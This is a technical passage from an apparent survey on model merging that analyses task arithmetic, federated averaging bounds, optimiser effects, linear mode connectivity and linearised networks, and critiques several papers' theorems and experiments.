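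Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, derived an exact expression for losses that need not be quadratic. They assume that fine-tuning includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, ½(θ − θ0)ᵀH0(θ − θ0), where the matrix H0 sets the strength of the penalty in each direction. An expert stops where the pull of its data balances the penalty, so H0(θi − θ0) = −∇L(θi, Di). The joint model θJ stops where the weighted pull of all the datasets balances the same penalty. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

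θJ − Σ wi θi = −Σ wi H0⁻¹ [∇L(θJ, Di) − ∇L(θi, Di)].

The bracket is the gradient mismatch, the difference between dataset i's gradient at the joint model and at its own expert. Averaging is exact if the weighted mismatches sum to zero. Using the expression directly to correct a merged model would require θJ, the joint model that merging is supposed to make unnecessary. Daheim and colleagues therefore approximate the mismatch by Hi(θJ − θi) and solve for θJ. The result is another curvature-weighted average that includes the penalty, and it is exact for linear models with squared error. Without the penalty, it reduces to (Σ wi Hi)⁻¹ Σ wi Hi θi.

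They tested this correction on RoBERTa, a language model that they first trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then trained copies of it on four other collections of reviews and sentences. Full curvature matrices are too large to compute for such a network, so they approximated each one by the average or sum of squared gradients for every parameter, ignoring interactions between parameters. Mean accuracy over the five datasets was 95.0% for a model trained on all the data, 94.1% for plain averaging and 94.5% for the corrected merge. The correction thus closed a little under half of the 0.9-point gap between plain averaging and joint training. RegMean, an earlier method that uses a similar curvature weighting within each linear layer, also reached 94.5%, while adding the full task vectors (λ = 1) gave only 91.8%. Across these merges, models with a larger gradient mismatch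 tended to have a higher test error.

Zangooei and colleagues report a much larger difference between merging and joint training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to judge whether an answer meets a given criterion, such as containing no hallucination. One expert trained on single answers and another on pairs of answers in which only one met the criterion. The joint model trained on both kinds of data, with single answers making up 50% to 54% of the examples. All the tests used single answers. Averaged over six criteria, the joint model scored 90.4 on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy that counts both classes equally. The equal-weight merge, which most closely matched the data shares, scored 83.4. The best of the three merges tested gave the single-answer expert 75% of the weight and scored 86.6, below the 87.9 that expert scored alone.

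They regard such a gap as evidence that the two kinds of data have different curvatures. But their theorem also assumes quadratic losses, experts at their exact optima and unlimited data, so a gap could also come from a failure of any of these assumptions. The joint run took about twice as many steps as each expert, and the merging method randomly dropped about a tenth of each expert's changes before averaging. The comparison also used only one training seed.

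These models used LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that keeps each original weight matrix fixed and learns a change to it in the form of a product BA of two thin matrices. To average such experts, a developer has to multiply out each product first, as Zangooei and colleagues did. Averaging the two A matrices and the two B matrices separately gives

¼B1A1 + ¼B2A2 + ¼(B1A2 + B2A1),

which halves each expert's proper contribution and adds cross terms that neither expert learned.

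### Task vectors as gradients

*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) proves the one-step equality for task arithmetic. In its theorem, each of N experts trains for k steps at rate η, and the joint run takes k steps at rate λη on the unweighted sum of the losses. After one step, the merged model θ0 + λ Σ τi is identical to the joint model. After more steps, they differ by a term proportional to η² plus smaller terms. The joint run is equivalent to training on equal shares at rate η when λ = 1/N, and at rate Nη when λ = 1.

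The paper states the equality for one epoch, but an epoch in the theorem is a single full-batch step. An ordinary epoch can take a thousand steps or more. The resulting task vector is a sum of updates computed at different weights, so the exact equality does not apply.

For k > 1, the second-order term in the theorem as printed lacks a factor of −λ, which appears in the last line of the proof. With that factor restored, the theorem agrees with the covariance formula at leading order when λ = 1/N.

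Zhou and colleagues also bound the size of the second-order term by the product of N, k(k−1)/2, the largest curvature, the largest gradient and a factor that depends on λ. This last factor is |λN + 1| in the theorem but |λN − 1| in the remark after it (the paper writes α for λ and T for N). Crisostomi, one of the paper's authors, uses |λN − 1| throughout the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* (2026).

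The minus sign cannot be right. For a plain average, λN = 1, so the bound would be zero and averaging would always match joint training up to terms in η³, but the one-parameter example, with λ = ½ and N = 2, has a second-order gap of 0.0018. The factor comes from the difference between λ times the summed gradients and a single dataset's gradient. If no gradient is longer than G, the scaled sum can be as long as λNG and the single gradient as long as G, so their difference can be as long as (λN + 1)G when they point in opposite directions. It is limited to |λN − 1|G only if all the datasets have the same gradient, in which case they don't conflict. With the plus sign and the missing λ restored, the bound for the example is 0.0162, which is valid but nine times the actual gap.

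Zhou and colleagues turn this into a bound for particular networks by limiting the curvature and the gradient using the size of the inputs and the product of the layers' norms. Such products grow quickly. Twelve layers with norms of 2 give 2¹² = 4,096, and the bound for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, contains the fourth power of this product. The proof for this bound also mistakenly treats the second derivative of a ReLU network's output with respect to its weights as zero. Even two active units in sequence compute w2w1x, whose mixed second derivative with respect to w1 and w2 is x. The general result, that the gap is of order η² and depends on curvature, doesn't need that assumption.

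The paper's experiments use seven image classification tasks to test whether early fine-tuning dominates the rest. The first epoch accounted for the largest share of the total gradient length, though by a smaller margin on some datasets. Zhou and colleagues report that the gradients of the first five epochs all had a cosine above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. Crisostomi describes the same analysis in terms of the cumulative change, whose cosine with the first epoch's change was above 0.8 after two epochs and above 0.6 after ten.

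A cumulative change can have a high cosine with its own first part even when the later parts are unrelated to the first. If the first epoch moves the weights by three units and each of the next nine moves them by one unit, all in orthogonal directions, the total change has a length of √18, and its cosine with the first epoch's change is 3/√18, or about 0.71. A cosine of 0.6 after ten epochs is therefore consistent with a large first epoch followed by changes in mostly unrelated directions.

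Zhou and colleagues also merged experts after one epoch and after convergence. The one-epoch merges performed about as well and needed much less training. An epoch here presumably means a full pass through the data, since a single gradient step would hardly have trained competitive experts. The result supports the idea that experts merge well early in training, before prolonged specialisation does damage. The comparison included no jointly trained model, so it does not show that early merges are close to joint training.

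In earlier work that the paper cites, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the experts briefly, merged them, used the result as the new base model and repeated the process. With a fixed training budget, merging more often gave better results. It should also bring the average closer to joint training, because under the second-order formula the gap within each round grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Dividing a run into R equal rounds therefore cuts the leading term of the total gap to about 1/R of its size with a single merge. In the one-parameter example, a single merge after ten steps leaves a gap of 0.056, while merging after both the fifth and the tenth step leaves 0.025. Merging after every full-batch step is the same as joint training. But frequent merging gives up the main compute saving for anyone comparing many mixtures, since each mixture then needs its own sequence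 of expert runs.

### Minibatches, momentum and Adam

Real fine-tuning differs from full-batch gradient descent in several ways, some of which weaken the equality more than others. One is the use of small random batches, which make the equality hold only on average. If four experts and a joint run each use batches of 100 examples, the merged model's first step draws on 400 examples and the joint model's on 100, so the joint step is noisier. The noise also changes the weights at which each run computes its later gradients. Building the joint batch from the experts' batches in the right proportions would make the first steps match exactly, but the later steps would still differ.

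Momentum, which adds a fading sum of past gradients to each step, is less of a problem, although Crisostomi lists it among the features that break the proof. The sum is still linear in the gradients, so if all runs use the same momentum setting and start without accumulated momentum, the terms in η still cancel and the second-order gap changes only in its coefficient, which is no longer T(T−1)/2.

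With Adam, the optimiser behind much language-model training, the merged and joint weights no longer match even at first order. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step of a new run, this amounts to dividing the gradient by its own absolute value, so each parameter with a non-zero gradient moves by about η, regardless of the gradient's size. The joint model moves according to the sign of the average gradient, while the merged model moves according to the average of the signs of the experts' gradients.

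Suppose two equally weighted datasets have gradients of 10 and −1 for some parameter. The average gradient is 4.5, so Adam's first joint step moves the parameter by −η. One expert moves it by −η and the other by +η, so their average does not move. In the example with L1 = (x − 1)²/2 and L2 = (y − 1)²/2, the first joint step goes to (η, η), but the average of the experts is at (η/2, η/2). The joint run therefore matches the sum of the task vectors from the first step. A smaller learning rate does not help, because the joint movement and the discrepancy shrink together.

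The match would return, approximately, if every run inherited the same squared-gradient averages from pre-training and these changed slowly. Every run would then rescale its gradients in the same way, and the argument for gradient descent would still hold. In practice the averages adapt to each run's own data. Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that separately pulls the weights towards zero, and used a setting that makes the squared-gradient average mostly reflect the last 20 steps or so. Their short expert runs used up to 5 billion tokens in batches of 2,048 sequences. If each sequence filled the model's limit of about 8,000 tokens, a 5-billion-token run took roughly 300 steps, long enough for the experts' averages to diverge. Their derivation assumes plain gradient descent, so it does not strictly apply to these runs.

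## What convexity guarantees

If every dataset's loss is convex, the merged model does at least as well on the mixture as the experts do on average. It can still do worse than the best expert, and much worse than the jointly trained model. A more detailed theory from federated learning, which trains one model on data held by many parties, also covers merging, but its worst-case guarantee for a single merge is no better than the one for a base model with no fine-tuning.

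### Jensen's inequality

A loss is convex if, on the straight line between any two points, it never rises above the chord that joins its values at the ends:

L(aθ + (1 − a)φ) ≤ aL(θ) + (1 − a)L(φ)

for any parameters θ and φ and any a between 0 and 1. Linear regression with squared error and logistic regression both have convex losses. Jensen's inequality extends the rule from two points to any weighted average. Write F(θ) = Σ wj L(θ, Dj) for the mixture loss. A weighted sum of convex losses is convex, so

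F(Σ wi θi) ≤ Σ wi F(θi).

The right-hand side is the weighted mean of the experts' losses on the whole mixture. It includes each expert's loss on datasets it never trained on, so it can be high. It is also never lower than the best expert's loss, so the inequality cannot show that merging beats picking that expert.

In the earlier one-parameter example, the losses θ²/2 and 9(θ − 1)²/2 are mixed in equal shares. The experts at 0 and 1 have mixture losses of 2.25 and 0.25, so by Jensen's inequality the averaged model's loss is at most 1.25. Its actual loss is 0.625, which is half that limit but two and a half times the loss of the expert at 1. The joint optimum has a loss of 0.225.

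A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Exchanging two hidden units leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so if the loss were convex, the midpoint between the original and the exchanged network would do at least as well as either. But at the midpoint the two units have identical weights, so the network effectively has one fewer unit, and a network that needs both will do worse. Experts that start from the same base model and move only a short way are less exposed to this problem, and the loss may be nearly convex close to a fine-tuned model. A guarantee for convex losses applies to a network only to the extent that its loss is nearly convex there.

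### Task arithmetic as one round of federated averaging

In federated averaging, a server sends the current model to N parties, such as hospitals. Each party takes K training steps on its own data and returns the new weights, but never the data. The server then moves the model by the average change, multiplied by an outer step β:

θ ← θ + (β/N) Σ (θi − θ).

This is one round, and the server normally runs many.

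Tao, Mason and colleagues (2024) point out in *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning* that task arithmetic is a single round of this procedure. One round from the base model gives θ0 + (β/N) Σ τi, and task arithmetic gives θ0 + λ Σ τi, so the two are identical when β = λN. (The paper writes T for the number of tasks, so its outer step is λT.) The plain average has β = 1, and the full sum of task vectors has β = N. This identity does not depend on convexity.

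Joint training is the opposite extreme, equivalent to merging after every full-batch step. With more than one step per round, training may miss the joint optimum even after unlimited rounds. In *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning*, Patel, Glasgow and colleagues (2024) derived a formula for the point the rounds converge to when the losses are quadratic. In the one-parameter example, with a learning rate of 0.01, it gives 0.9 (the joint optimum) for one step per round, 0.865 for ten and 0.612 for a hundred. As the number of steps per round grows, the result approaches 0.5, the plain average of the experts' optima.

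### The worst case for a single merge

Federated learning theory compares the merged model with θ⋆, the parameters that minimise the mixture loss F. Joint training would reach this minimum if it ran to completion. Tao and colleagues assume convex losses, equal shares, plain averaging, and the same constant learning rate and number of steps K for every expert. Four other numbers describe the problem:

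- **H** limits the curvature. Moving the parameters by a distance d changes any dataset's gradient by at most Hd. (H is a single number here, not a matrix.)
- **B** limits the distance from the base model to θ⋆.
- **σ** limits the noise in the gradients, which comes from using random batches.
- **ζ⋆** measures data heterogeneity. At θ⋆ the datasets' gradients cancel out, but each may be large on its own. Their mean squared length is at most ζ⋆².

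If ζ⋆ = 0, the same parameters are optimal for every dataset. In the one-parameter example, the two gradients at the joint optimum are 0.9 and −0.9, so ζ⋆ = 0.9.

The main theorem concerns the excess loss, which is the merged model's expected mixture loss minus the loss at θ⋆. Up to constant factors, its worst-case value is

HB² + (Hσ²B⁴)^(1/3) / K^(1/3) + σB/√(NK) + (Hζ⋆²B⁴)^(1/3).

| Term | Source of the error | Effect of longer expert runs |
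|---|---|---|
| HB² | Only one round to cover the distance to θ⋆ | None |
| (Hσ²B⁴)^(1/3) / K^(1/3) | Noise that drives the experts apart | Halves with 8 times the steps |
| σB/√(NK) | Noise that remains after averaging | Halves with 4 times the steps |
| (Hζ⋆²B⁴)^(1/3) | Disagreement between the datasets | None |

Training the experts longer never removes HB² or the heterogeneity term, but adding rounds shrinks both toward zero. With R rounds, HB² becomes HB²/R, and the heterogeneity term shrinks by a factor of R^(2/3).

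The HB² term can arise even when the datasets agree on the best parameters. Patel and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with two losses like the earlier pair (x − 1)²/2 and (y − 1)²/2. The plain average of the experts gets only halfway to the shared optimum, however long they train, while the sum of their task vectors (β = 2) can reach it in one round. But for other quadratic losses with a shared optimum, Patel and colleagues prove that no choice of β or learning rate brings the excess loss below the order of HB²/R.

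The theorem therefore gives no assurance that a single merge improves on the base model. Since the gradient of F is zero at θ⋆, the limit on curvature alone implies

F(θ0) − F(θ⋆) ≤ HB²/2.

Thus, even before any fine-tuning, the base model has a guarantee as good as the theorem's first term. In the one-parameter example, HB² is 7.29 and the heterogeneity term is 1.68. Averaging reduces the excess loss from the base model's 2.03 to 0.40, but this improvement does not follow from the theorem.

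Tao and colleagues also conclude from the last term that data heterogeneity makes task arithmetic worse. This is plausible, but the theorem does not show it for one round. If ζ⋆ is no larger than HB, the heterogeneity term is no larger than HB², so, leaving noise aside, the bound is of the same order with or without it. If ζ⋆ is much larger, the bound exceeds what a developer could achieve with a learning rate close to zero, which leaves the base model almost unchanged. A later lower bound in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?* (Patel, Stich and colleagues, 2026) accordingly caps this term at HB².

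They also argue that a good pre-trained model helps because it starts closer to θ⋆. A smaller B does reduce every term, but it also lowers the limit on the base model's own loss. For example, halving B divides both HB² and HB²/2 by four. Better pre-training therefore strengthens both guarantees, but this doesn't show that merging adds anything.

The paper gives its lower bound as a minimum over all problems that meet the assumptions, which would mean that every such problem has at least this much error. That cannot be right, because the error is zero when the base model is already at θ⋆, θ⋆ minimizes the loss on every dataset, and the gradients have no noise. In that case, fine-tuning doesn't change the model. The theorem that Tao and colleagues cite, from Patel and colleagues (2024), shows only that there is some problem on which federated averaging does this badly for any learning rate.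 Merging can do far better on other problems.

The theorem limits the merged model's loss but not the distance between its weights and θ⋆. A convex loss can be almost flat in some directions, so a merged model can be far from θ⋆ and still have little excess loss. If the curvature of F is at least μ > 0 in every direction, a model with excess loss e is at most √(2e/μ) from θ⋆. With e = 0.02 and μ = 0.01, the distance can be as large as 2. The theorem does not assume a positive μ, and without one, the excess loss does not limit the distance.

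### A better guarantee when curvatures are similar

Patel and colleagues (2026) obtain a more useful result by also limiting how much the datasets' curvatures differ. Let δ be the limit on the typical difference between one dataset's curvature and the mean curvature (the paper writes τ). For one round, one of their upper bounds is, up to constants,

HB²/K + σB/√K + δB² + ζ⋆B.

The HB² term now shrinks as the experts train for longer. If δ is a thousandth of H and ζ⋆ is a thousandth of HB, long runs reduce the bound to about 0.002HB², times an unknown constant. Unless that constant is very large, this is far below the base model's HB²/2. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that merged and joint models coincide when quadratic losses have the same curvature. The bound is of little use when the curvatures differ widely, as they do in the one-parameter example (1 and 9).

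The bound applies to an average of the experts' weights over all their training steps, but developers usually merge only the final weights. Patel and colleagues' lower bound applies to the final weights, and it includes an error from heterogeneity even when the losses on the datasets have the same curvature at every point.

For example, suppose a loss g(s) for a single parameter s has curvature H/2 to the left of zero and H to the right. The first dataset's loss is g(s) + ζs and the second's is g(s) − ζs. The added terms cancel in the mixture, so the joint optimum is at 0. The first expert ends at −2ζ/H and the second at ζ/H, because the loss is flatter on the left and its slope takes longer to balance the added term. Their average is −ζ/(2H), which has an excess loss of ζ²/(16H). This happens even though the two losses have the same curvature at each value of s, because the experts end up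 at values where the curvature differs.

### Different learning rates and run lengths

Developers often merge experts trained with different learning rates or numbers of steps, a difference that Tao and colleagues call training heterogeneity. An expert's task vector is the sum of its steps, each a gradient multiplied by the learning rate. If ci is the sum of expert i's learning rates over all its steps, the merged model follows the experts' average gradients with weights ci / Σ cj, not with equal weights. An expert with 3,000 steps has three times the influence of one with 1,000 steps at the same learning rate, and the merge behaves more like training on a 75/25 mixture than on a 50/50 one.

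This description works best early in training, because an expert barely moves once it has converged. The unequal weighting is also sometimes appropriate. If every expert trains for one epoch, a dataset three times as large gets three times as many steps, so it has roughly the influence it would have in the pooled data.

Tao and colleagues adapted four methods from federated learning. FedNova divides each task vector by ci, so that long or fast runs do not dominate, and then rescales the total. FedGMA shrinks the changes to parameters that the task vectors move in different directions. The median method takes the median change for each parameter, and centred clipping shortens any task vector longer than a threshold.

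They tested these methods on CLIP ViT-B/32 and the eight image tasks from the original task arithmetic experiments. For each task, they chose the learning rate and run length that gave the best validation accuracy. They then merged every combination of two or more experts, 247 in all, with λ tuned on validation data. The table gives the normalised accuracy of the merge of all eight, which is its accuracy as a percentage of the experts' accuracy. The experts in the last row all trained with the same learning rate and number of steps.

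| Method | All eight experts | Merges that beat task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 67.3 | – |
| FedGMA | 68.6 | 40.5% |
| FedNova | 69.6 | 63.6% |
| Median | 74.6 | 67.6% |
| Centred clipping | 74.8 | 91.5% |
| Task arithmetic, matched training | 77.3 | 92.3% |

Much of the damage evidently came from the expert trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Validation selected a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for SVHN and 10⁻⁵ for every other task. The SVHN task vector had a length of 23.9, while the others were between 1.9 and 3.1. Centred clipping raised normalised accuracy on traffic signs from 41.0 to 73.9, but lowered it on SVHN from 78.6 to 58.5. When the experts had matched training, the corrections were little use. The median method improved only 5.7% of the merges, FedGMA 9.7% and centred clipping 49.4%.

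Tao and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that training heterogeneity is a greater practical problem than data heterogeneity. Matching the training raised the score by 10 points, but the merged model was still almost 23 points below the experts. The experiments used the same eight datasets throughout and included no jointly trained model, so they cannot show how much of the remaining gap comes from differences between the datasets.

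The results for language models were mixed. Tao and colleagues merged three public versions of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned for following instructions, mathematics and code. The models' task vectors had lengths of 142.6, 52.6 and 5.1 respectively. The code model's was so short partly because its developers had used QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA. When all three were merged, centred clipping scored higher than task arithmetic on grade-school mathematics problems (62.9% against 58.5%) but lower on the HumanEval coding test (20.1% against 25.2%). Shortening the longest task vectors therefore does not necessarily improve performance on a task whose vector is very short.

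Training the experts for longer can also make the merged model worse. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, averaged ResNet image classifiers after 1,000 to 4,000 steps of fine-tuning. With more steps, the merged model's loss rose for some network sizes and fell for others. They argue that federated optimisation theory cannot explain this because it predicts steady improvement with more steps. They argue instead that longer runs make each expert depend more on its particular training examples, so the merged model generalises less well.

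However, the theory does not always predict steady improvement. Both Li and colleagues and Tao and colleagues use a bound for non-convex losses that, for one round with equal run lengths, contains a term proportional to K − 1 and to the squared data heterogeneity. This term grows as the experts train for longer and drift apart. Li and colleagues also add a generalisation term proportional to η²K, where η is the learning rate, but it stays constant as K grows under the learning rate of √(N/K) that the rest of their bound assumes. The experiment is good evidence that longer expert runs can harm a merge, but not that poor generalisation is the cause.

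### Datasets drawn from the same source

One-shot averaging has a much stronger guarantee when the datasets are random samples from the same source. Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, considered S examples divided at random among N machines, with n = S/N on each. Every machine finds the parameters that minimise the loss on its own examples, and the server averages them. The expected squared distance between this average and the best parameters for the whole source is of order

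1/S + 1/n².

Fitting one model to all S examples gives an error of order 1/S, which no method can improve on in general. Averaging therefore matches pooled training, up to a constant factor, when the number of machines N is below about √S, which is 1,000 machines for a million examples.

The first term comes from random error and the second from bias. The random error in each machine's estimate has a variance of order 1/n, and because these errors are independent, averaging N estimates reduces the variance to 1/(nN) = 1/S. Each estimate also has a bias of order 1/n, which averaging does not reduce because it is the same on every machine. The second term is the square of this bias, 1/n². With a million examples split across 100 machines, 1/n² is a hundredth of 1/S. With the same examples split across 10,000 machines, it is a hundred times 1/S, and pooled training is much better. Zhang and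 colleagues also devised a correction that estimates the bias from a subsample on each machine and reduces the second term to 1/n³.

This guarantee covers weights as well as loss, because the average and the pooled model are both close to the same point. It requires a convex loss with a unique minimum, positive curvature there, and curvature that changes smoothly nearby. Zhang and colleagues show that averaging can fail without the last condition. In their example, the curvature jumps at the minimum, much as in the example with g(s). The resulting bias is so large that the average's error is of order 1/n, no better than one machine's. *A review of distributed statistical inference* (2023) notes that the average and the pooled estimate agree to first order, but that the second-order error can matter for nonlinear models.

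Adding examples does not remove the error when the datasets come from different sources. In the one-parameter example, the average stays at 0.5 and the joint optimum at 0.9 no matter how many examples each dataset has.

### Whether large pre-trained models need only one round

*Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024), which is unrelated to MergeMix, argues that large pre-trained models need only one round of federated fine-tuning. It bounds the difference between the results of one round and several by a product of the loss's curvature, the size of the weight changes relative to the base model, the number of steps, the number of parties and the norm of the base model's weight vector. Estimates of the first two factors were much smaller for large pre-trained models than for small models. The derivation ignores the learning rate, so the bound cannot give the actual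 size of the difference. The comparison also does not separate the effect of size from that of pre-training, because some of the small models were trained from scratch.

The main experiments compared one round of training with three, using the same total number of steps, on language models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. Most experiments divided a single dataset at random among ten parties, which is close to the favourable case that Zhang and colleagues analysed. With the Wizard instruction data, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model trained with LoRA scored 47.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after one round and 46.8% after three. The base model scored 46.2%, so fine-tuning produced little improvement for the extra rounds to affect.

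Wang and colleagues also tried a harder split, in which ten parties had MMLU multiple-choice questions and ten had Wizard data. The scores below are from MT-bench, a chat test that GPT-4 marks out of 10.

| Model | Base | LoRA, three rounds | LoRA, one round | Full, three rounds | Full, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 3.47 | 3.65 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 2.38 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | 3.60 | 3.46 | 3.66 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
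| Llama (7 billion) | 2.86 | 2.99 | 3.54 | 2.31 | 2.21 |
| Llama (13 billion) | 2.69 | 2.86 | 3.26 | 3.05 | 2.62 |

All four models did better with one round than with three when trained with LoRA, but worse with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. This fits the idea that small weight changes make extra rounds less necessary, but it doesn't show that one round is enough for large models in general. After one round of full fine-tuning, every model scored below its base model. Much of this decline probably came from the multiple-choice data, since full fine-tuning on those data alone also lowered all four scores.

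The experiments do not include a model trained on the pooled data. Even with three rounds, the experts can drift far apart between merges, because each round makes one or two passes through the local data. A single round could therefore match three rounds and still fall well short of joint training.

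## Networks that behave almost linearly

A neural network's loss is not convex over long distances, but models fine-tuned from the same base model often stay in a region where the network's outputs change almost linearly with its weights. This helps explain why averaging their weights works at all. However, the average can differ from the jointly trained model even when the network is exactly linear in its weights.

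### Reordering the hidden units

Exchanging hidden units, as noted earlier, leaves a network's outputs unchanged. In symbols, if a network multiplies its input x by a matrix W1, applies a function σ to each hidden unit and multiplies the result by W2, then

(W2P⁻¹) σ(PW1x) = W2 σ(W1x)

for every matrix P that merely reorders the units. Ten hidden units have about 3.6 million orderings, so up to that many different sets of weights compute the same function.

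Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can fail completely. For example, a network can compute the target |x| exactly by adding two ReLU units, one with input weight 1 for positive inputs and one with input weight −1 for negative inputs. Swapping the units changes the input weights to −1 and 1, but the network still computes |x|. The average of the two networks has input weights of 0 and 0, so it outputs 0 for every x.

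Networks trained from different random starting points can differ by a reordering of their units. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reorders one network's units to match the other's. This removed the rise in loss along the straight line between the weights of wide, independently trained image classifiers, but not narrow ones. Averaging many networks requires orderings that suit all of them at once, and *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the existing evidence covered only pairs.

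Experts fine-tuned from one base model largely avoid this problem because their units start in the same order. But aligning units well does not resolve a conflict between datasets. In *Toward Data Efficient Model Merging between Different Datasets without Performance Degradation*, Yamada, Yamashita and colleagues (2023) trained one network on handwritten digits and another, from a different random start, on rotated copies. They reordered the units to bring the networks' weights as close together as they could, then averaged the weights. The merged model's accuracy on the combined data was 98.5% with no rotation, 89.7% at 45 degrees and 70.9% at 90 degrees. When they tried many other orderings at 90 degrees, those with closer weights did not reliably give a better merged model.

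### Linear mode connectivity

Two trained networks have linear mode connectivity if the error stays low along the straight line between their weights. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measure the barrier on this line, which is the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the two networks. They treat a barrier below 2 percentage points as no barrier.

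Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, made two copies and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order. With k = 0, the error along the straight line between the two copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. A short period of shared training removed this rise in error, taking 3% of the full run for ResNet-20 on small images and 20% for the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Because splitting later also gave the copies less time to drift apart, they repeated the test on two of the networks with a full-length run after the split, and the results hardly changed.

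Pre-training is a very long period of shared training, so these results make the success of model soups less surprising. But both copies in these experiments trained on the same data. When the datasets differ, the absence of a barrier is much weaker evidence that the averaged model will perform well. Suppose a mathematics expert has an error of 10% on mathematics and 50% on code, a code expert has the reverse, and both errors change steadily along the line between them. The midpoint then has an error of 30% on each task. This equals the mean of the errors at the two ends, so neither task has a barrier, but a jointly trained model might have an error of 12% on both.

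A stricter definition requires the loss to be nearly constant along the line. If this held for both tasks, the midpoint would match each expert on its own task, but the mathematics expert would also already be as good at code as the code expert. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* that models fine-tuned on different tasks may not meet this definition.

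Straight lines of low loss can also connect the joint model to other solutions without passing through the average. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) compared a network trained on two tasks together with one trained on them in sequence. When joint training started from the first task's solution, low-loss lines connected its result to the sequentially trained network's weights after the first task and after the second. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) takes this to mean that the joint solution lies in the low-loss region around the first task's solution, which does not imply that it lies halfway between two experts. With the earlier losses (x − 1)²/2 and (y − 1)²/2, a line of zero loss connects the joint optimum at (1, 1) to each expert, measured on that expert's dataset, but the experts' midpoint has a positive loss on both datasets.

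### Linearised networks and the tangent kernel

Close to the base model, a first-order expansion approximates the network's output f for an input x:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0)ᵀ(θ − θ0).

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. The linearised network f_lin can still depend on x in a complicated way, but it is linear in θ apart from a constant. Averaging the weights therefore averages the outputs exactly:

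f_lin(x; Σ wi θi) = Σ wi f_lin(x; θi).

The neural tangent kernel, k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0)ᵀ∇f(x′; θ0), describes how training on one example affects the output for another. With the squared-error loss ½(f − y)², one gradient step on an example x′ with answer y′ changes the output for x by η(y′ − f(x′))k(x, x′), where η is the learning rate. If the kernel is zero for two examples, training on one does not change the output for the other. The kernel stays fixed in a linearised network but changes during ordinary training.

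Linearising the network also makes the usual losses convex in the weights. Squared error is convex in the network's outputs. So is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which equals −zc + log Σ exp(zj), where zj is the network's score for class j and c is the correct class. The first term is linear, and the second is convex because its second derivative along any direction is a variance, which cannot be negative. Moving the weights of a linearised network along a straight line moves its outputs along a straight line, so a loss that is convex in the outputs is also convex in the weights.

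Jensen's inequality then applies exactly, but the merged and joint models can still differ. With squared error, the curvature Hi is the average of ∇f(x; θ0)∇f(x; θ0)ᵀ over the inputs in dataset i, so it depends on the questions but not the answers. If two datasets have the same questions and different answers, their curvatures are equal, and the merged model matches the joint model after any number of full-batch steps. Mathematics and code datasets contain different questions, so their curvatures generally differ, and so do the merged and joint models.

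To test whether ordinary fine-tuning is close to linear, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied task vectors from normally fine-tuned CLIP models to the linearised network. Accuracy would barely change if fine-tuning were linear, but it fell significantly on single tasks, and it also fell when they added the task vectors for all eight image tasks from the original task arithmetic experiments. They then fine-tuned the linearised network itself and added the resulting task vectors. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with normalised accuracy (relative to the single-task models) in brackets.

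| Network and task vectors | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary network, ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 (76.5) | 75.5 (80.0) | 85.1 (88.8) |
| Linearised network, ordinary fine-tuning | 57.1 (81.9) | 65.0 (85.2) | 75.2 (90.0) |
| Linearised network, linearised fine-tuning | 76.5 (85.4) | 81.3 (86.0) | 88.5 (93.5) |

The drop of 10 to 14 points between the second and third rows shows that task arithmetic does not rely only on the linear part of the network. Linearised fine-tuning still improved the merged model by 3 to 6 points, with the smallest gain for the largest model. It requires roughly twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and the resulting model requires two to three times as much to run.

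Linearised experts can also be weaker before merging. In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) report a single-task accuracy of 87.5% for linearised CLIP models on six tasks, compared with 93.8% for ordinary ones. The table shows gains over other merged models. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tuned the scaling coefficient and did not train a model on all eight tasks together.

### Weight disentanglement

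Since linearity did not explain their results, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed weight disentanglement instead. Let 𝒟t be the set of inputs that belong to task t, and assume that these sets do not overlap. A network is weight disentangled for a set of task vectors if

f(x; θ0 + Σ αt τt) = Σ gt(x; αt τt) + g0(x),

where gt is zero for inputs outside 𝒟t and g0 is zero for inputs that belong to any of the tasks. For an input from task t, only gt remains, so the output is the same as if τt were the only task vector added. The functions gt need not be linear in the weights.

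The disentanglement error for two tasks measures how often adding the second task vector changes the prediction on the first task's inputs, and vice versa. For CLIP, it was small near the base model and grew once the coefficients on the task vectors exceeded 1. Pre-training seems essential. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialised ViT-B/32 networks, single-task accuracy averaged 48.5%, but adding the task vectors gave 5.5%, hardly better than the untrained network's 5.3%.

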